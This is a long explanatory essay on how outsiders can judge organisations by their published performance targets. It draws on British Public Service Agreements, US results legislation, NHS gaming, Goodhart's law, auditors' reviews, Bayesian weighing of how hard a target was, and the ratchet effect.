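# Whether published measurable targets let outsiders judge how an organisation performs

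## What a published target is meant to tell outsiders

A performance target is a statement that some measure of an organisation's work will reach a given level by a given date. Governments set targets for hospitals, schools and police forces, charities set them for the programmes their donors pay for, and companies set them for emissions, workplace injuries or, more recently, the safety of the AI systems they build. Many organisations use their targets only for internal management. Others publish them, usually with the claim that publication lets people judge the organisation by its results. When his government published targets for every department in 1998, Tony Blair wrote in the foreword to HM Treasury's *Public Services for the Future* that "we are making it possible for everyone to judge whether we meet them".

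In practice, "everyone" here means outsiders, people who must judge the organisation from what it publishes or what they can obtain without its permission. Donors and journalists are usually outsiders, and members of parliament often are too.

### The parts of a target

In a Commons debate in February 2004, Tony Wright, then chairman of the Public Administration Committee, used the example of the fundraising thermometers outside many churches (Hansard, 2004). Suppose a church promises to raise £20,000 for a new roof by Christmas. That sum and date are the target. The indicator is the measure used to track progress, here the balance of the roof fund. The baseline is the balance when the thermometer goes up, together with its existing trend. If the fund held £6,000 and was growing by £500 a month, it would have reached £11,000 after ten months without an appeal. The outturn is the level the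 church reports at the deadline, say £19,000. The decision rule, set in advance, determines which outturns meet the target. If parishioners have promised a further £1,500 but not yet paid it, the church has met its target only if the rule counts promises as well as cash.

Organisations can easily leave out the rule for deciding whether a target has been met, and without it outsiders may be unable to interpret a whole set of results. The Blair government claimed to have met 85 per cent of its 1998 targets, while the Opposition claimed it had failed to meet 38 per cent, although the two figures add up to 123 per cent. Wright's committee traced every target through the departments' own reports and found that it could call both sides right or both sides wrong, depending on what "partly met" and "not yet met" meant.

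### The argument for publishing

The case for published targets rests on accountability, a word with many loose meanings. Bovens defines it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007): an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

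Published targets are meant to help the people who pay for an organisation or depend on it, because they know far less about its work than it does. The Treasury gave this reason in 1998, saying that for lack of objective information the public had found it almost impossible to check whether services were good enough. Without a target, an organisation can wait until the year is over and then choose the most favourable figures. A target fixed in advance takes away some of this freedom. If a government has promised to cut the time from arrest to sentence for persistent young offenders from 142 days to 71, it can't easily cite the number of new court buildings as its achievement instead. At the deadline, even readers who know nothing about courts can compare the result with the promise. Voters, ministers, donors or customers are then expected to reward or punish the organisation, and its managers,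 anticipating this, should work harder from the start.

A published target does all this only under conditions that publication does not guarantee. It limits excuses only while the indicator and the decision rule stay the same. The gap between target and result is informative only if the result is reported accurately, and it reflects on the organisation only if the organisation's own work moved the figure. Rewards and punishments follow only if some forum imposes them. Bovens argues that openness is not accountability in his sense, because it need not lead to scrutiny by anyone in particular, and that being answerable differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of sanctions.

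In the British case, external scrutiny was the weak part from the beginning. When the Liberal Democrat MP Malcolm Bruce asked in November 1998 what external scrutiny the government planned, the Treasury minister Stephen Byers replied that Parliament and the public would receive annual reports on performance (Hansard, 1998), which described the information to be supplied rather than how it would be scrutinised. About eight years later, *Performance anxiety* (Talbot and Johnson, 2007) examined what Commons select committees had done with those reports. It found that one or two had produced substantial work, but the overall picture was "scrutiny lite", and the Public Accounts Committee, the senior committee for this purpose, appeared to have done very little.

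### Where organisations publish targets

The *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* required US federal agencies to publish goals for each programme and report the results every year. An agency that missed a goal had to explain why and give a plan and schedule for reaching it. The Congressional Research Service describes the Act as the first law to require most agencies to set goals and measure performance. The first purpose Congress listed in it was to improve public confidence in the federal government by holding agencies accountable for results.

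The Act defines a "performance goal" as "a target level of performance expressed as a tangible, measurable objective". It distinguishes output measures, which record activity or effort, from outcome measures, which assess results against the programme's purpose. Where performance was hard to quantify, the budget office could let an agency describe in words a minimally effective programme and a successful one, precisely enough for an independent person to determine which description the results fitted. Congress amended the Act in 2010 and 2024, and it is still in force, but the duty to publish has not kept the public well informed. *Government Performance Management* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that the White House budget office had archived the previous administration's material on Performance.gov, the central website for results, and posted the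 president's management agenda there, but had not otherwise updated the site.

The British counterpart was the Public Service Agreement (PSA) between a department and the Treasury. Each PSA named the responsible minister and set out the department's aims, budget, published targets and plans for greater productivity. The first set, from December 1998, contained over 500 targets, according to the Treasury's press release *Public services for the future* (1998). By March 2001 there were about 160, and the National Audit Office reported in *Measuring the performance of government departments* that more than two thirds of them concerned outcomes such as health and educational achievement.

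The documents also included many aims that were not targets. The New Statesman compared the Department for Culture's promise to link 75 per cent of libraries to the internet with the Foreign Office's first objective, to "build a modern Nato", which specified no level or date. The coalition government abolished PSAs in 2010, according to the Health Foundation.

Charities and companies publish targets under looser arrangements. A charity's donors pay for a service that somebody else receives, often in another country, so they lack even the rough knowledge of its quality that a patient or parent has. When a company misses a purely voluntary pledge, nobody outside has a right to an explanation, and Bovens's forum consists only of whoever happens to be reading. AI developers' safety goals are pledges of this kind, and the developers usually grade their own results.

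### Four situations behind one good result

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (*British Medical Journal*), asked what a reader may conclude when an organisation reports a success. Between 2001 and 2005 the English health service publicly rated each of its trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances) from zero to three stars. Trusts that failed on a few key targets risked a zero, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved enormously. At the end of March 1998, 185,000 patients in England had waited more than nine months for admission to hospital; seven years later the reported number was 41.

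Such a regime also invites gaming, which means improving the reported figure without bringing about the improvement behind the target. Because of gaming, Bevan and Hood argue, a report that meets the target is compatible with four situations, and neither government nor the public can tell which one they are looking at:

1. All is well, and performance is as desired everywhere, whether anyone measures it or not.
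2. Performance is as desired where there is a measure, at the cost of unacceptably poor performance where there is none.
3. The figures look fine, but what staff did runs against the purpose of the target ("hitting the target and missing the point").
4. The organisation has missed the target and hidden the fact, by ambiguous reporting or by outright fabrication.

Different evidence exposes each kind of failure. People discover concealment by checking the reported figures against the records or a second source, as investigators did with some ambulance response times.

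Checking the accuracy of a hospital's published figures would not reveal that it neglects patients the target leaves out, since the figures may be correct. Eye services in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. To discover this harm, outsiders would have to look at the related care that the target didn't cover.

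Missing the point is a different problem, because the damage occurs within the activity that the target covers. English general practices had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days, and many responded by refusing to book anything further ahead. In one survey, 30 per cent of patients said they could not make an appointment three or more working days in advance. The figures for quick access were good, but access had become worse for patients who wanted to book ahead. To judge whether the work itself improved, the reader has to compare the indicator with the purpose it stands for.

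No single piece of evidence shows that all is well. A reader can conclude this only by ruling out the other possibilities on Bevan and Hood's list. Even then, because Bevan and Hood were concerned with gaming, the list doesn't rule out an honest success that is worth little. The target may have been so easy that the organisation would have reached it by carrying on as before, or the result may have come from something outside, such as a growing economy. It is a separate task to find out how hard the target was and what would have happened without the organisation.

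How much an outsider can learn from a figure also depends on the indicator. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", such as waiting times, from which one can more or less read performance, and "tin openers", such as a hospital's death rate, which give a reason to investigate. Anyone who treats a death rate as a verdict will condemn some good hospitals and pass some bad ones. For much of health care, including most clinical quality, they found no usable data of either kind.

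### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, is the tendency of measures to lose their value under pressure. According to *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving* (2025), Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regular pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it in order to control something. He was writing about monetary policy. A central bank that sees the money supply and inflation move together may try to hold down inflation by holding down the money supply. Commercial banks then devise new instruments that function as money but fall outside the official count. The statistic still measures what it did before, but it is no longer a guide to inflation.

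The popular form of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, traces these words to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. They are shorter and easier to remember than Goodhart's, but they claim much more. Goodhart wrote only that a relation between two quantities tends to collapse under pressure. Taken literally, the popular version would mean that no published target can inform anybody, which seems too strong. When the indicator is itself a large part of what people want, as a short wait is for a patient in pain, there is little relation to collapse, and the main worry is false reporting. But pressure can break the link when the indicator stands in for something else, as a test score does for education, even if every figure remains true. Goodhart's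 wording is also more useful to an outsider, because it suggests checking whether the indicator still moves with other evidence of the same result, preferably evidence that nobody is rewarded for.

### Steering, informing and sanctioning

People disagree about targets partly because they use the same word for three purposes: telling staff what matters most this year, informing the public, and giving someone grounds for a sanction. The National Audit Office, in its guide *Setting Key Targets for Executive Agencies*, expects the same five to ten targets to drive improvement inside an agency and to help Parliament and the public judge its performance.

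In *Why Measure Performance?* (2003), Behn lists eight purposes for which public managers measure performance and argues that no single measure suits them all. To motivate staff, a manager needs figures on output almost as the work happens. Evaluating an agency requires data on its outcomes, which may arrive years later, as well as its costs and the effect of outside conditions, so that one can compare the outcomes with what would have happened had the agency not acted. A weekly count of arrests might work very well for motivating staff but be nearly worthless for evaluation. Another purpose on Behn's list is promotion, which means convincing legislators, journalists and citizens that the agency is doing a good job. An agency that publishes figures for that reason has only a limited interest in informing people.

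A target can guide an organisation well even when the organisation misses it. Lord Browne, then head of BP, told Wright's committee that his company often missed its targets and that failing was sometimes very good, provided you knew why and learned from it. The chief constable of Thames Valley, where robbery was high and rising, said that a target for reducing it had energised the whole force. Neither man was claiming that an outsider could grade the organisation by its results against the target.

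Sanctions change how people respond to a target, but the evidence on their effects is mixed. From 2001 to 2003, reported waiting for hospital admission improved in England, where managers' jobs were at risk, and worsened in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. Bevan and Hood cite the auditor general for Wales, who criticised the Welsh approach for offering neither strong incentives nor sanctions. The threat probably did improve the English figures, but managers under threat also have the strongest motive for gaming, and the comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain was real.

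Sanctions also affect which targets an organisation will agree to. Estelle Morris, education secretary until 2002, had promised to resign if schools missed their literacy and numeracy targets. The schools improved a great deal but fell short of the exact numbers, and she resigned after pressure from the Opposition. Public Finance's *Morris and Boateng differ on worth of targets* (2003) reports that in March 2003 she warned MPs that ministers whose careers depended on such targets would be reluctant to commit themselves to meaningful ones. Wright made the same point in the Commons. He said no minister could stand up there and say what Lord Browne had said about failure, and that the more people lost their jobs over narrow misses, the stronger the temptation would be to retreat to "floor targets" that a department was sure to reach.

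## Check that the target could be missed

Before asking whether an organisation met its target, an outsider should work out which results would have counted as a miss. If the organisation could have claimed success whatever happened, its claim is not evidence that it performed well, even if its figures are accurate. An outsider needs only the wording of the target and any notes published with it to check this.

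### Seven things to look for

An organisation that is prepared to fail will state in advance:

1. what it will count;
2. over which population;
3. from what baseline;
4. by what date;
5. from which data source;
6. by what decision rule;
7. who will decide whether the result meets the rule.

Whether buses meet a punctuality target depends on what counts as on time. According to the National Audit Office's *Fourth Validation Compendium Report* (2007), a bus could be up to 5 minutes 59 seconds late and still count as on time outside London, while the limit in London was 4 minutes 59 seconds. A bus running five and a half minutes late would have counted as on time in Leeds but not in London. If an organisation doesn't define its terms in advance, it can later choose a definition that its results meet.

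The population a target covers matters just as much. The UK environment department promised to bring cases of BSE ("mad cow disease") below 30 a year by 2006. The National Audit Office's *Second Validation Compendium Report* (2006) reproduces the department's published rule, which counted only cases in Great Britain that farmers had identified from clinical signs. The rule excluded imported infections and cases found through the testing programme that the European Commission required. A reader who knew this could allow for it. Without a published rule, the department could have waited for the total and then decided which cases to count.

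An organisation that publishes no baseline can measure its improvement from its worst year, and a faulty baseline can also exaggerate improvement. The Department for Constitutional Affairs aimed to increase the number of family court orders settled by consent by 2.8 per cent over three years. Some staff had not realised they had to record whether a case was settled by consent. When they all began doing so in April 2005, recorded settlements rose by 6.8 per cent in a month, more than twice the target for the whole period. The department agreed with the Treasury to print an explanation beside the figure.

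A target without a deadline cannot be missed, because the organisation can always say it has not been met yet. Organisations can also make it unclear whether they have met a deadline by reporting forecasts together with results. In July 2002 the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told MPs that 75 per cent of her department's 1998 targets "have been met or are on course to be met". Her answer, as printed in Hansard (2002), does not give separate figures for the two groups.

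Organisations need to name the data source because they often hold two versions of the same result. The education department's performance tables for primary schools left out some refugee pupils, while its national test results included them. The department said beforehand which version it would use for each part of its target. Otherwise, it could have used the more flattering one.

Even a precise decision rule can be weaker than the promise it belongs to. The Department for Transport promised that the ten largest urban areas in England would meet their local congestion targets. But under its rule, the overall target would count as met if, on average, travel on the chosen routes rose by 4.4 per cent while journey times per mile rose by 3.6 per cent. One city could miss its local target badly and the overall target could still be met, provided that other cities did well enough to make up for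 it.

A vague rule for judging a target leaves whoever applies it free to choose the answer. In a December 2005 performance report, the Cabinet Office graded itself "on course" for two of its three current targets and "broadly on course" for the third. Outsiders could not show that the last grade was wrong, because "broadly" has no fixed meaning.

The same questions apply to the milestones in the UK government's later "Plan for Change" and to an AI developer's promise to test its models "appropriately" before release.

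### Technical notes

From the 2000 Spending Review, the Treasury required each department to publish a technical note explaining to the lay reader how it would measure performance against each PSA target. The note had to give the baseline, define the key terms, and state the territory covered and how the department would assess success. It also had to describe the data, including who produced them and how their quality was checked. These requirements cover most of the seven items above, but departments did not have to say who would judge the result.

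The notes became more necessary as the targets became more ambitious. According to the National Audit Office (2001), outcome targets grew from 15 per cent of the first set to the large majority by 2001. The number of operations, an output, is fairly easy to count, but an outcome such as "improved health" means little until somebody has chosen a measure.

The Treasury minister Ruth Kelly told MPs in November 2003 that the note for her department's economic targets "sets out exactly how performance will be judged" (Hansard, 2003), but not every department's note did so. The education department's note on test results for 11-year-olds runs to more than a page. It lists the kinds of school it excludes, including those with ten or fewer pupils taking the tests, and gives a rounding rule under which 84.5 per cent would count as 85. But half of the target was to have "significantly reduced" by 2006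 the number of schools where fewer than 65 per cent of pupils reached the expected level. The note gives the baselines, 2,978 schools in English and 4,061 in maths, but not how large a reduction would be significant, so the department could have announced success after a fall of 200 schools or of 2,000.

### The auditors' reviews

In March 2006 the National Audit Office published its review of the data systems that 18 departments used to collect, process and report figures for all 122 PSA targets for 2003–06. The targets contained nearly 300 sub-targets, which departments assessed with nearly 500 different measures. One Home Office target covered crime and the fear of crime, the gap between the worst areas and comparable ones, and separate reductions in vehicle crime, burglary and robbery, each with its own percentage and date.

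The auditors first checked whether each system measured every aspect of performance mentioned in its target. For 63 per cent of targets it did, for 31 per cent it measured only some aspects, and for the remaining 6 per cent the department had no adequate system. So for more than a third of targets, nobody could have used the department's figures to establish that it had met the whole target.

They then rated the systems:

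| Rating | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Fit for purpose | 30% |
| Broadly appropriate, but the system needs strengthening | 29% |
| Broadly appropriate, but the department needs to explain the data's limits better | 18% |
| Not fit for purpose | 12% |
| Not established | 6% |
| Too early to judge | 5% |

The first three rows add up to the review's more favourable figure, that 77 per cent of systems provided a broadly appropriate basis for measuring progress. The middle categories covered different problems. Systems that needed strengthening mostly had poor controls over how staff collected and documented the data, so the department did not know how accurate the figures were. Where the auditors wanted better explanation, the data had limits that the department could not remove at reasonable cost and had not made clear to readers. Customs and Excise, for example, reported that 12.9 per cent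 of VAT went unpaid in 2003–04. Its technical note gave an accuracy range of about plus or minus 4 per cent, but its performance report omitted it, so readers could not tell whether a small improvement was real.

Most of the unfit systems failed because of their design. The Northern Ireland Office had promised to improve public views of the "fairness, effectiveness and accessibility" of criminal justice, but collected views only on fairness. The trade department had a three-year target to improve innovation in the economy, but measured it with a survey held every four years. At most one survey could fall within the three years, so the department could not measure any change during them. The housing department reported separately on eight indicators of the balance between supply and demand without saying how they combined into an overall result. If five had improved and three had worsened,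 readers would not have known whether that was a success.

The auditors gave two common reasons for such failures. Departments had either defined the target poorly or included concepts that were hard to measure, or they had relied on data they already collected without checking that it suited the purpose. Many of the problems could be fixed. When the auditors went back to five departments they had examined in 2004, those departments had dealt with weaknesses in 20 of 46 systems.

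For its third review, the National Audit Office examined 65 systems behind 46 of the next set of targets, for 2005–08, in six departments. The auditors saw no significant improvement since 2004. About 75 per cent of the systems were broadly appropriate, but fewer than half of these were fully fit for purpose, and in nearly 20 per cent of cases the system was either unfit or did not exist. The fifth review, *Measuring Up*, reported a small improvement but still rated 11 per cent of systems red.

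The wording of the targets was part of the problem. Schagen's *Review of Data Systems Underpinning DfES SR2004 PSA Targets* (2006), a consultant's report to the education department, covered 14 targets. For eight of them, it suggested that the department could have improved the wording or put a number on the improvement it expected. Most of the data systems were older than the targets and served other purposes. Schagen noted that departments could not reword a target once they had set it, and recommended involving analysts while the wording could still be changed.

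Similar gaps still appear. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General aims each year for 100 per cent of the committee chairs it surveys to find its advice helpful, but it surveys them only every two years. In the years between, it cannot miss the target, and the results table in its *Impact 1* reads "100% when last assessed". The UK government's *Regulator KPI dashboard*, which includes figures for 2025–26, reports "limited data" for assessing the Competition and Markets Authority against the authority's new ambitions.

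A good rating from the auditors does not prove that a target was demanding, or even clear. In 2007 they rated the data on rail punctuality fit for purpose. The target was to reach at least 85 per cent by 2006 "with further improvement by 2008", so an extra tenth of a percentage point would have been enough improvement. The transport department settled on a figure for March 2008, 89.4 per cent, only during 2007. The auditors were also not vouching for the results themselves. Public Finance's *Treasury rebuffs calls for more scrutiny of Whitehall targets* (2003) reported that MPs wanted them to do this and the Treasury refused.

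### How many targets did the government meet?

Loose rules for deciding whether a target was met cause more confusion when somebody adds up the results. In 2002 the Treasury reported that 87 per cent of the 1998 targets were "met or partly met". It had an interest in the overall count because, according to a reply by the Treasury minister Paul Boateng in Hansard (2002), the count was part of its report on one of its own targets.

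On 25 November 2002 the Opposition sent the Treasury a 300-page dossier with a very different count. Michael Howard, the shadow chancellor, told the Commons that the government had failed or was failing on 40 per cent of the targets it set in 1998 and 75 per cent of those it set in 2000. Boateng replied that the figures appeared to be "absolute nonsense" (Hansard, 2003). Howard's second figure needs care because the 2000 targets covered 2001 to 2004, so many of the failures he counted must have been forecasts.

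The government's description of the figure also changed. Gordon Brown, then chancellor, told a Commons committee in December 2002 that 87 per cent of the targets "were met on time" and 93 per cent "were met subsequently", according to Public Finance's *Brown defends targets as a tool for improvement* (2002). This description omitted the word "partly", which returned five weeks later when Boateng gave the calculation in a written answer in Hansard (2003). The Treasury had assessed 194 targets and judged 169 of them, or 87 per cent, met or partly met. Another 11 had since been "met or nearly met", bringing the total to 180, or 93 per cent.

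When the Liberal Democrat MP Matthew Taylor asked how many of these the government had only partly met, Boateng repeated the 87 per cent figure and turned to numeracy. The target was for 75 per cent of 11-year-olds to reach the standard, and 73 per cent had done so, up from 62 per cent under the Conservatives. This was a reasonable defence of the policy, because schools had made most of the improvement asked of them, but it did not answer Taylor's question about how many missed targets like this one the total included.

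The number of targets assessed is also surprisingly low. The Treasury had announced over 500 in 1998, and Public Finance's *Whitehall surprises by meeting ambitious PSAs* put the first set at more than 600. The MPs on Tony Wright's Public Administration Select Committee explained why in *On target?* (July 2003). According to HSJ (2003), they found the 87 per cent figure valid but misleading, because it covered only the main targets and left out those without performance data. They also considered the Opposition's figure of 38 per cent missed misleading.

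Both figures could come from the same records. Suppose the government set 200 targets and has fully met 100, partly met 40 and missed 20, with no data for the other 40. If it leaves out those without data and counts "partly met" as success, it has met 140 out of 160, or 87.5 per cent. If its opponents leave out the same 40 but count "partly met" as failure, it has missed 60 out of 160, or 37.5 per cent. A stricter reader, who wants evidence that the government met each target in full, finds it for only half of the 200.

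Outsiders who asked for the breakdown did not get it. In May 2000 Michael Portillo, Howard's predecessor, asked how many targets the government had met in full and how many it had abandoned, and the minister referred him to the departments' annual reports (Hansard, 2000). A peer who asked for each department's success rate in 2003 received a list of White Papers and a description of the reporting arrangements (Hansard, 2003). To learn more, they would have had to trace the targets one by one, as Wright's committee did.

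### Rewriting a vague target

One of the Department for Transport's targets for 2005–08 read: "By 2007-08, make journeys more reliable on the strategic road network". It has a date and names the roads, but almost any result could pass. If delays grew, the department could point to fewer road closures, or to drivers who said that they were satisfied. The department did in fact write a rule that could fail, and the 2007 review describes it:

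| Item | Published target | Department's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | "More reliable" journeys | Delay, meaning actual journey time minus the time in free-flowing traffic |
| Population | The strategic road network | The worst 10% of daytime journeys on each listed route |
| Baseline | None | August 2004 to July 2005 for most routes |
| Date | 2007–08 | 2007–08 |
| Data source | None | Road sensors, traffic cameras and outside sources |
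| Decision rule | None | Met if average delay is lower than in the baseline period |
| Who decides | Not stated | The department, in its own reports |

The target can be restated in one sentence: "In 2007–08, average delay on the worst tenth of daytime journeys on the listed routes will be lower than it was in the baseline year." This version could clearly be missed, and at the time of the department's annual report in May 2007, it was not being met. Delay had risen by about 5.6 per cent, or 12 seconds for every ten miles of the worst journeys.

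The rule still has gaps. Any reduction counts, even one too small for a driver to notice. Because of data problems, the monitoring covered only 91 of the 103 listed routes by late spring 2007, and a department could affect the average by choosing which routes to leave out. A tighter rule would set a minimum reduction and specify in advance how to treat routes with poor data.

The rewritten target is easier to judge than the original, but meeting it would only partly fulfil the original promise. To most drivers, a reliable journey is a predictable one. A road with the same 20-minute delay every morning is slow but reliable, because commuters can leave earlier, yet the rule counts the whole delay against it. The rule also leaves out night journeys, and because it uses an average, the target can be met while a bad route gets worse, if other routes improve enough.

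Organisations can also pursue a precise target without serving its purpose. In the 2004 debate in Hansard, Wright quoted an example from Sir Andrew Turnbull, then head of the civil service, about a target to increase the number of farmland birds. Turnbull said the easiest way to meet it was to breed birds in cages and release them, although the government really wanted better care of the countryside.

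### When the important thing is hard to measure

Defenders of loosely worded targets reply that what matters most is often hardest to measure, so insisting on targets that can be missed will push organisations towards trivial ones. The National Audit Office accepted that departments face this dilemma, since simple measures may not capture the outcome they want, while complex ones are harder to support with sound data. Wright similarly thought that quality of care would go unvalued while crude quantities received attention. The Ministry of Defence's first target was to achieve the objectives that ministers set for military operations, which is hard to quantify but surely matters more than the ministry's target for annual efficiency gains.

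Some things that look unmeasurable can be measured with more work. The education department, for example, worked with academic experts to develop clear tests of two-year-olds' language development. The environment department promised to bring 95 per cent of nationally important wildlife sites into "favourable condition" by 2010. Somebody has to judge the condition of each site, but an outsider can still use the total if the assessors apply the same standard every year. American agencies may describe success in words instead of numbers, which also allows a judgement that could go against them.

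These methods will not work for every aim. When they don't, the reply is a good reason to leave the aim off the list of targets. The organisation can still publish the aim and describe the progress it believes it has made, as long as it does not later count the aim in a percentage of targets met.

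## Judge how hard the target was to meet

Outsiders learn little from even a precisely worded target if almost any organisation would have met it. Suppose a water company promises to answer 90 per cent of complaints within a year. A badly run company would keep that promise nearly as often as a well-run one, so the company's success would hardly help customers judge whether it is well run.

### What a success is worth as evidence

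The value of a success depends on how likely it was for a good organisation and how likely for a poor one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, puts this exactly:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(met | good) / P(met | poor)

The prior odds are the reader's odds, before seeing the result, that the organisation is good, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. P(met | good) is the probability that a good organisation would meet the target, and P(met | poor) is the same probability for a poor one. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75 per cent probability that the organisation is good.

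Suppose a reader initially thinks an organisation is equally likely to be good or poor. If a good organisation had a 0.95 chance of meeting the target and a poor one had a 0.85 chance, success multiplies the odds that the organisation is good by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. The probability that it is good rises from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. If the target were harder, and the chances were 0.60 and 0.20, success would triple the odds and raise the probability to 75 per cent.

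For a missed target the reader uses the chances of missing it instead. These are 0.05 and 0.15 for the easy target, which leaves a 25 per cent probability that the organisation is good. For the harder target they are 0.40 and 0.80, which leaves about 33 per cent. The same results appear if one imagines 100 good and 100 poor organisations facing each target:

| | Easy target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
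| Good organisations that meet it | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Poor organisations that meet it | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of those meeting it that are good | 95 of 180 (53%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of those missing it that are good | 5 of 20 (25%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

Missing the easy target is therefore far more informative than meeting it: a miss changes the reader's estimate by 25 percentage points, and a success by about three. But only 20 of the 200 organisations miss, so most of the time the reader learns very little. An easy target occasionally exposes a bad organisation but cannot identify an excellent one. The Institute for Government (2024), in advice to ministers, finds a similar limit when targets are used to improve performance: they can be powerful in raising minimum standards but are not effective at driving excellence.

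The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A reader who gave the organisation a one in five chance of being good would raise that to 43 per cent after it met the harder target. That is a large increase, but the reader would still think the organisation is probably not good.

A target helps the reader judge an organisation when good organisations are much more likely to meet it than poor ones, and difficulty alone does not ensure this. If a seaside museum promises record summer attendance and the result depends mostly on the weather, good and poor museums might each have a 30 per cent chance of success. The ratio of their chances is then one, so meeting the target is no evidence that the museum is good.

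Gaming narrows that gap. The British government promised to process 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by 30 April 2020, a demanding target at the time. According to the Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services*, the government met it only by encouraging tests of low-priority cases and reclassifying what counted as a test. If such methods raised a poor organisation's chance of reporting success on the harder target from 0.20 to 0.50, the ratio of a good organisation's chance to a poor one's would fall from 3 to 1.2. A reported success would then be only slightly better evidence of a good organisation than success on the easy target.

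### Estimating difficulty from outside

Organisations do not publish these probabilities, so a reader has to estimate them roughly. The earlier trend is usually the best place to start. On its earlier trend, the church with the roof fund would have reached £11,000 by Christmas without any appeal. It had to raise £9,000 more than that to keep its promise of £20,000, but would have needed only £1,000 more if it had promised £12,000.

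A trend can make a target look easier than it is when the first gains are the easiest. In 1997 the new Labour government promised that by 2002, 80 per cent of 11-year-olds in England would reach the required standard in English and 75 per cent in maths. The 1997 results were 63 and 62 per cent (Hansard, 2003), so schools had to gain 17 points in English and 13 in maths within five years. Garner (2002) recalls that in the first year of the government's literacy and numeracy programmes, English results rose by six points and maths by ten. Ministers talked of reaching the targets a year early. Michael Barber, who ran the department's standards unit, urged caution because the children still below the standard would increasingly be those who had special needs or did not speak English. In 2002 maths reached 73 per cent, two points short of the target.

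Results from similar organisations are a useful second check. If most comparable councils reached the same level without having promised it, the target was easy to meet. The organisations compared need to be similar in size and starting point. In the 2004 Hansard debate, Tony Wright said it would make no sense to give every church the same fundraising target regardless of its circumstances. David Taylor, the MP for North-West Leicestershire, complained in the same debate that the University Hospitals of Leicester trust had dropped from two stars to none. He blamed an administrative error and a very large emergency unit that had exceeded an absolute limit but not the relative one. A fixed limit is harder for a large unit to stay within than for a small one.

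Some organisations state in advance how confident they are of meeting a target, as Anthropic has done for safety goals. This is useful because the organisation knows things about its own work that outsiders don't. But a stated confidence of 60 per cent doesn't show how likely a worse organisation would have been to meet the same target. An organisation may also understate its confidence so that success looks more impressive. Readers can check for this once there are enough results, because about six in ten of the targets given a 60 per cent chance should be met. If nine in ten are met, the organisation has been making its targets look harder than they were.

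An organisation's whole record can reveal easy targets even when no single target looks suspicious. Suppose it has 20 independent targets. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the organisation will meet 16 on average, and its chance of meeting all 20 is about 1 per cent (0.8 to the power of 20). If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance of meeting all 20 is about 36 per cent. A reader who sees 20 successes out of 20 therefore has good reason to suspect that the targets were easy.

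That calculation needs care when the targets depend on the same thing. If all 20 would be met in a growing economy and missed in a recession, a perfect record is much less surprising. A perfect record could also have worse explanations than easy targets, such as false reporting or quietly dropping targets that were going badly. The organisation may also be exceptionally good, though it would then be fair to ask why it had not promised more.

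Boateng, the Treasury minister, told MPs in March 2003 that he could not envisage every target being met in a system worthy of the government's ambitions, because targets exist to "challenge and stretch and motivate", Public Finance reported. By that reasoning, a department that met all its targets should have had to explain why.

### Why organisations set soft targets

One cause of soft targets is basing the next target on the last result. This is best known from centrally planned economies, where planners raised a factory's target after it had met or exceeded the old one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled mathematically how a manager weighs the reward for doing better now against the more ambitious targets that will follow. This produces the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back performance to keep the next target low.

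A two-year example shows why a manager can be better off holding back. A clinic can treat 100 patients a week with ordinary effort, or 110 if its manager works much harder. She values the evenings she would lose at £6,000 a year. She receives £1,000 for each weekly patient above the target and loses £1,000 for each one below it. The first year's target is 100, and the second year's target will equal the first year's result.

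If she works hard in the first year, she earns £10,000, or £4,000 after the cost of her effort. Her target then rises to 110. In the second year she can work hard for no bonus, at a cost of £6,000, or relax and lose £10,000. She works hard, and finishes the two years £2,000 worse off than if she had never tried. If she holds back in the first year, she earns nothing and her target stays at 100. She then works hard in the second year and finishes £4,000 ahead. If her employer had fixed the target at 100 for both years, she would have worked hard in both and finished £8,000 ahead.

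Holding back also misleads outsiders. The clinic could have treated 110 patients a week from the beginning, but the public record would show it meeting its target exactly in the first year and beating it by ten patients a week in the second, which looks like improvement.

Over a longer period the loss of incentive can be severe, even if the target moves only part of the way towards the last result. Suppose the target shifts each year by a fraction λ of the gap between the last result and the last target, and the manager discounts future money at an annual rate r. One extra unit this year earns the full bonus now, but raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. Subtracting the discounted value of the lost future bonuses leaves r/(r + λ) of this year's bonus. If the discount rate is 5 per cent and the target closes half the gap each year, the extra unit is worth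 about 9 per cent of its advertised bonus.

The ratchet effect weakens when people can go elsewhere. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) report an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market and almost none with it, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a hospital or a ministry, but it suggests that outsiders should be most suspicious of a target where a single body provides the service and negotiates with a single funder.

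Even people who approve of targets describe the ratchet as natural. In the Institute for Government's *Estelle Morris*, an interview about her years as an education minister, Morris says that no politician can set a harder target unless the previous one has been reached, and that she never knew a head teacher who asked staff to do nearly as well as last year. She meant this as reassurance, since a harder target then shows past success. But it also gives a school that expects a difficult next year a reason not to do too well this year.

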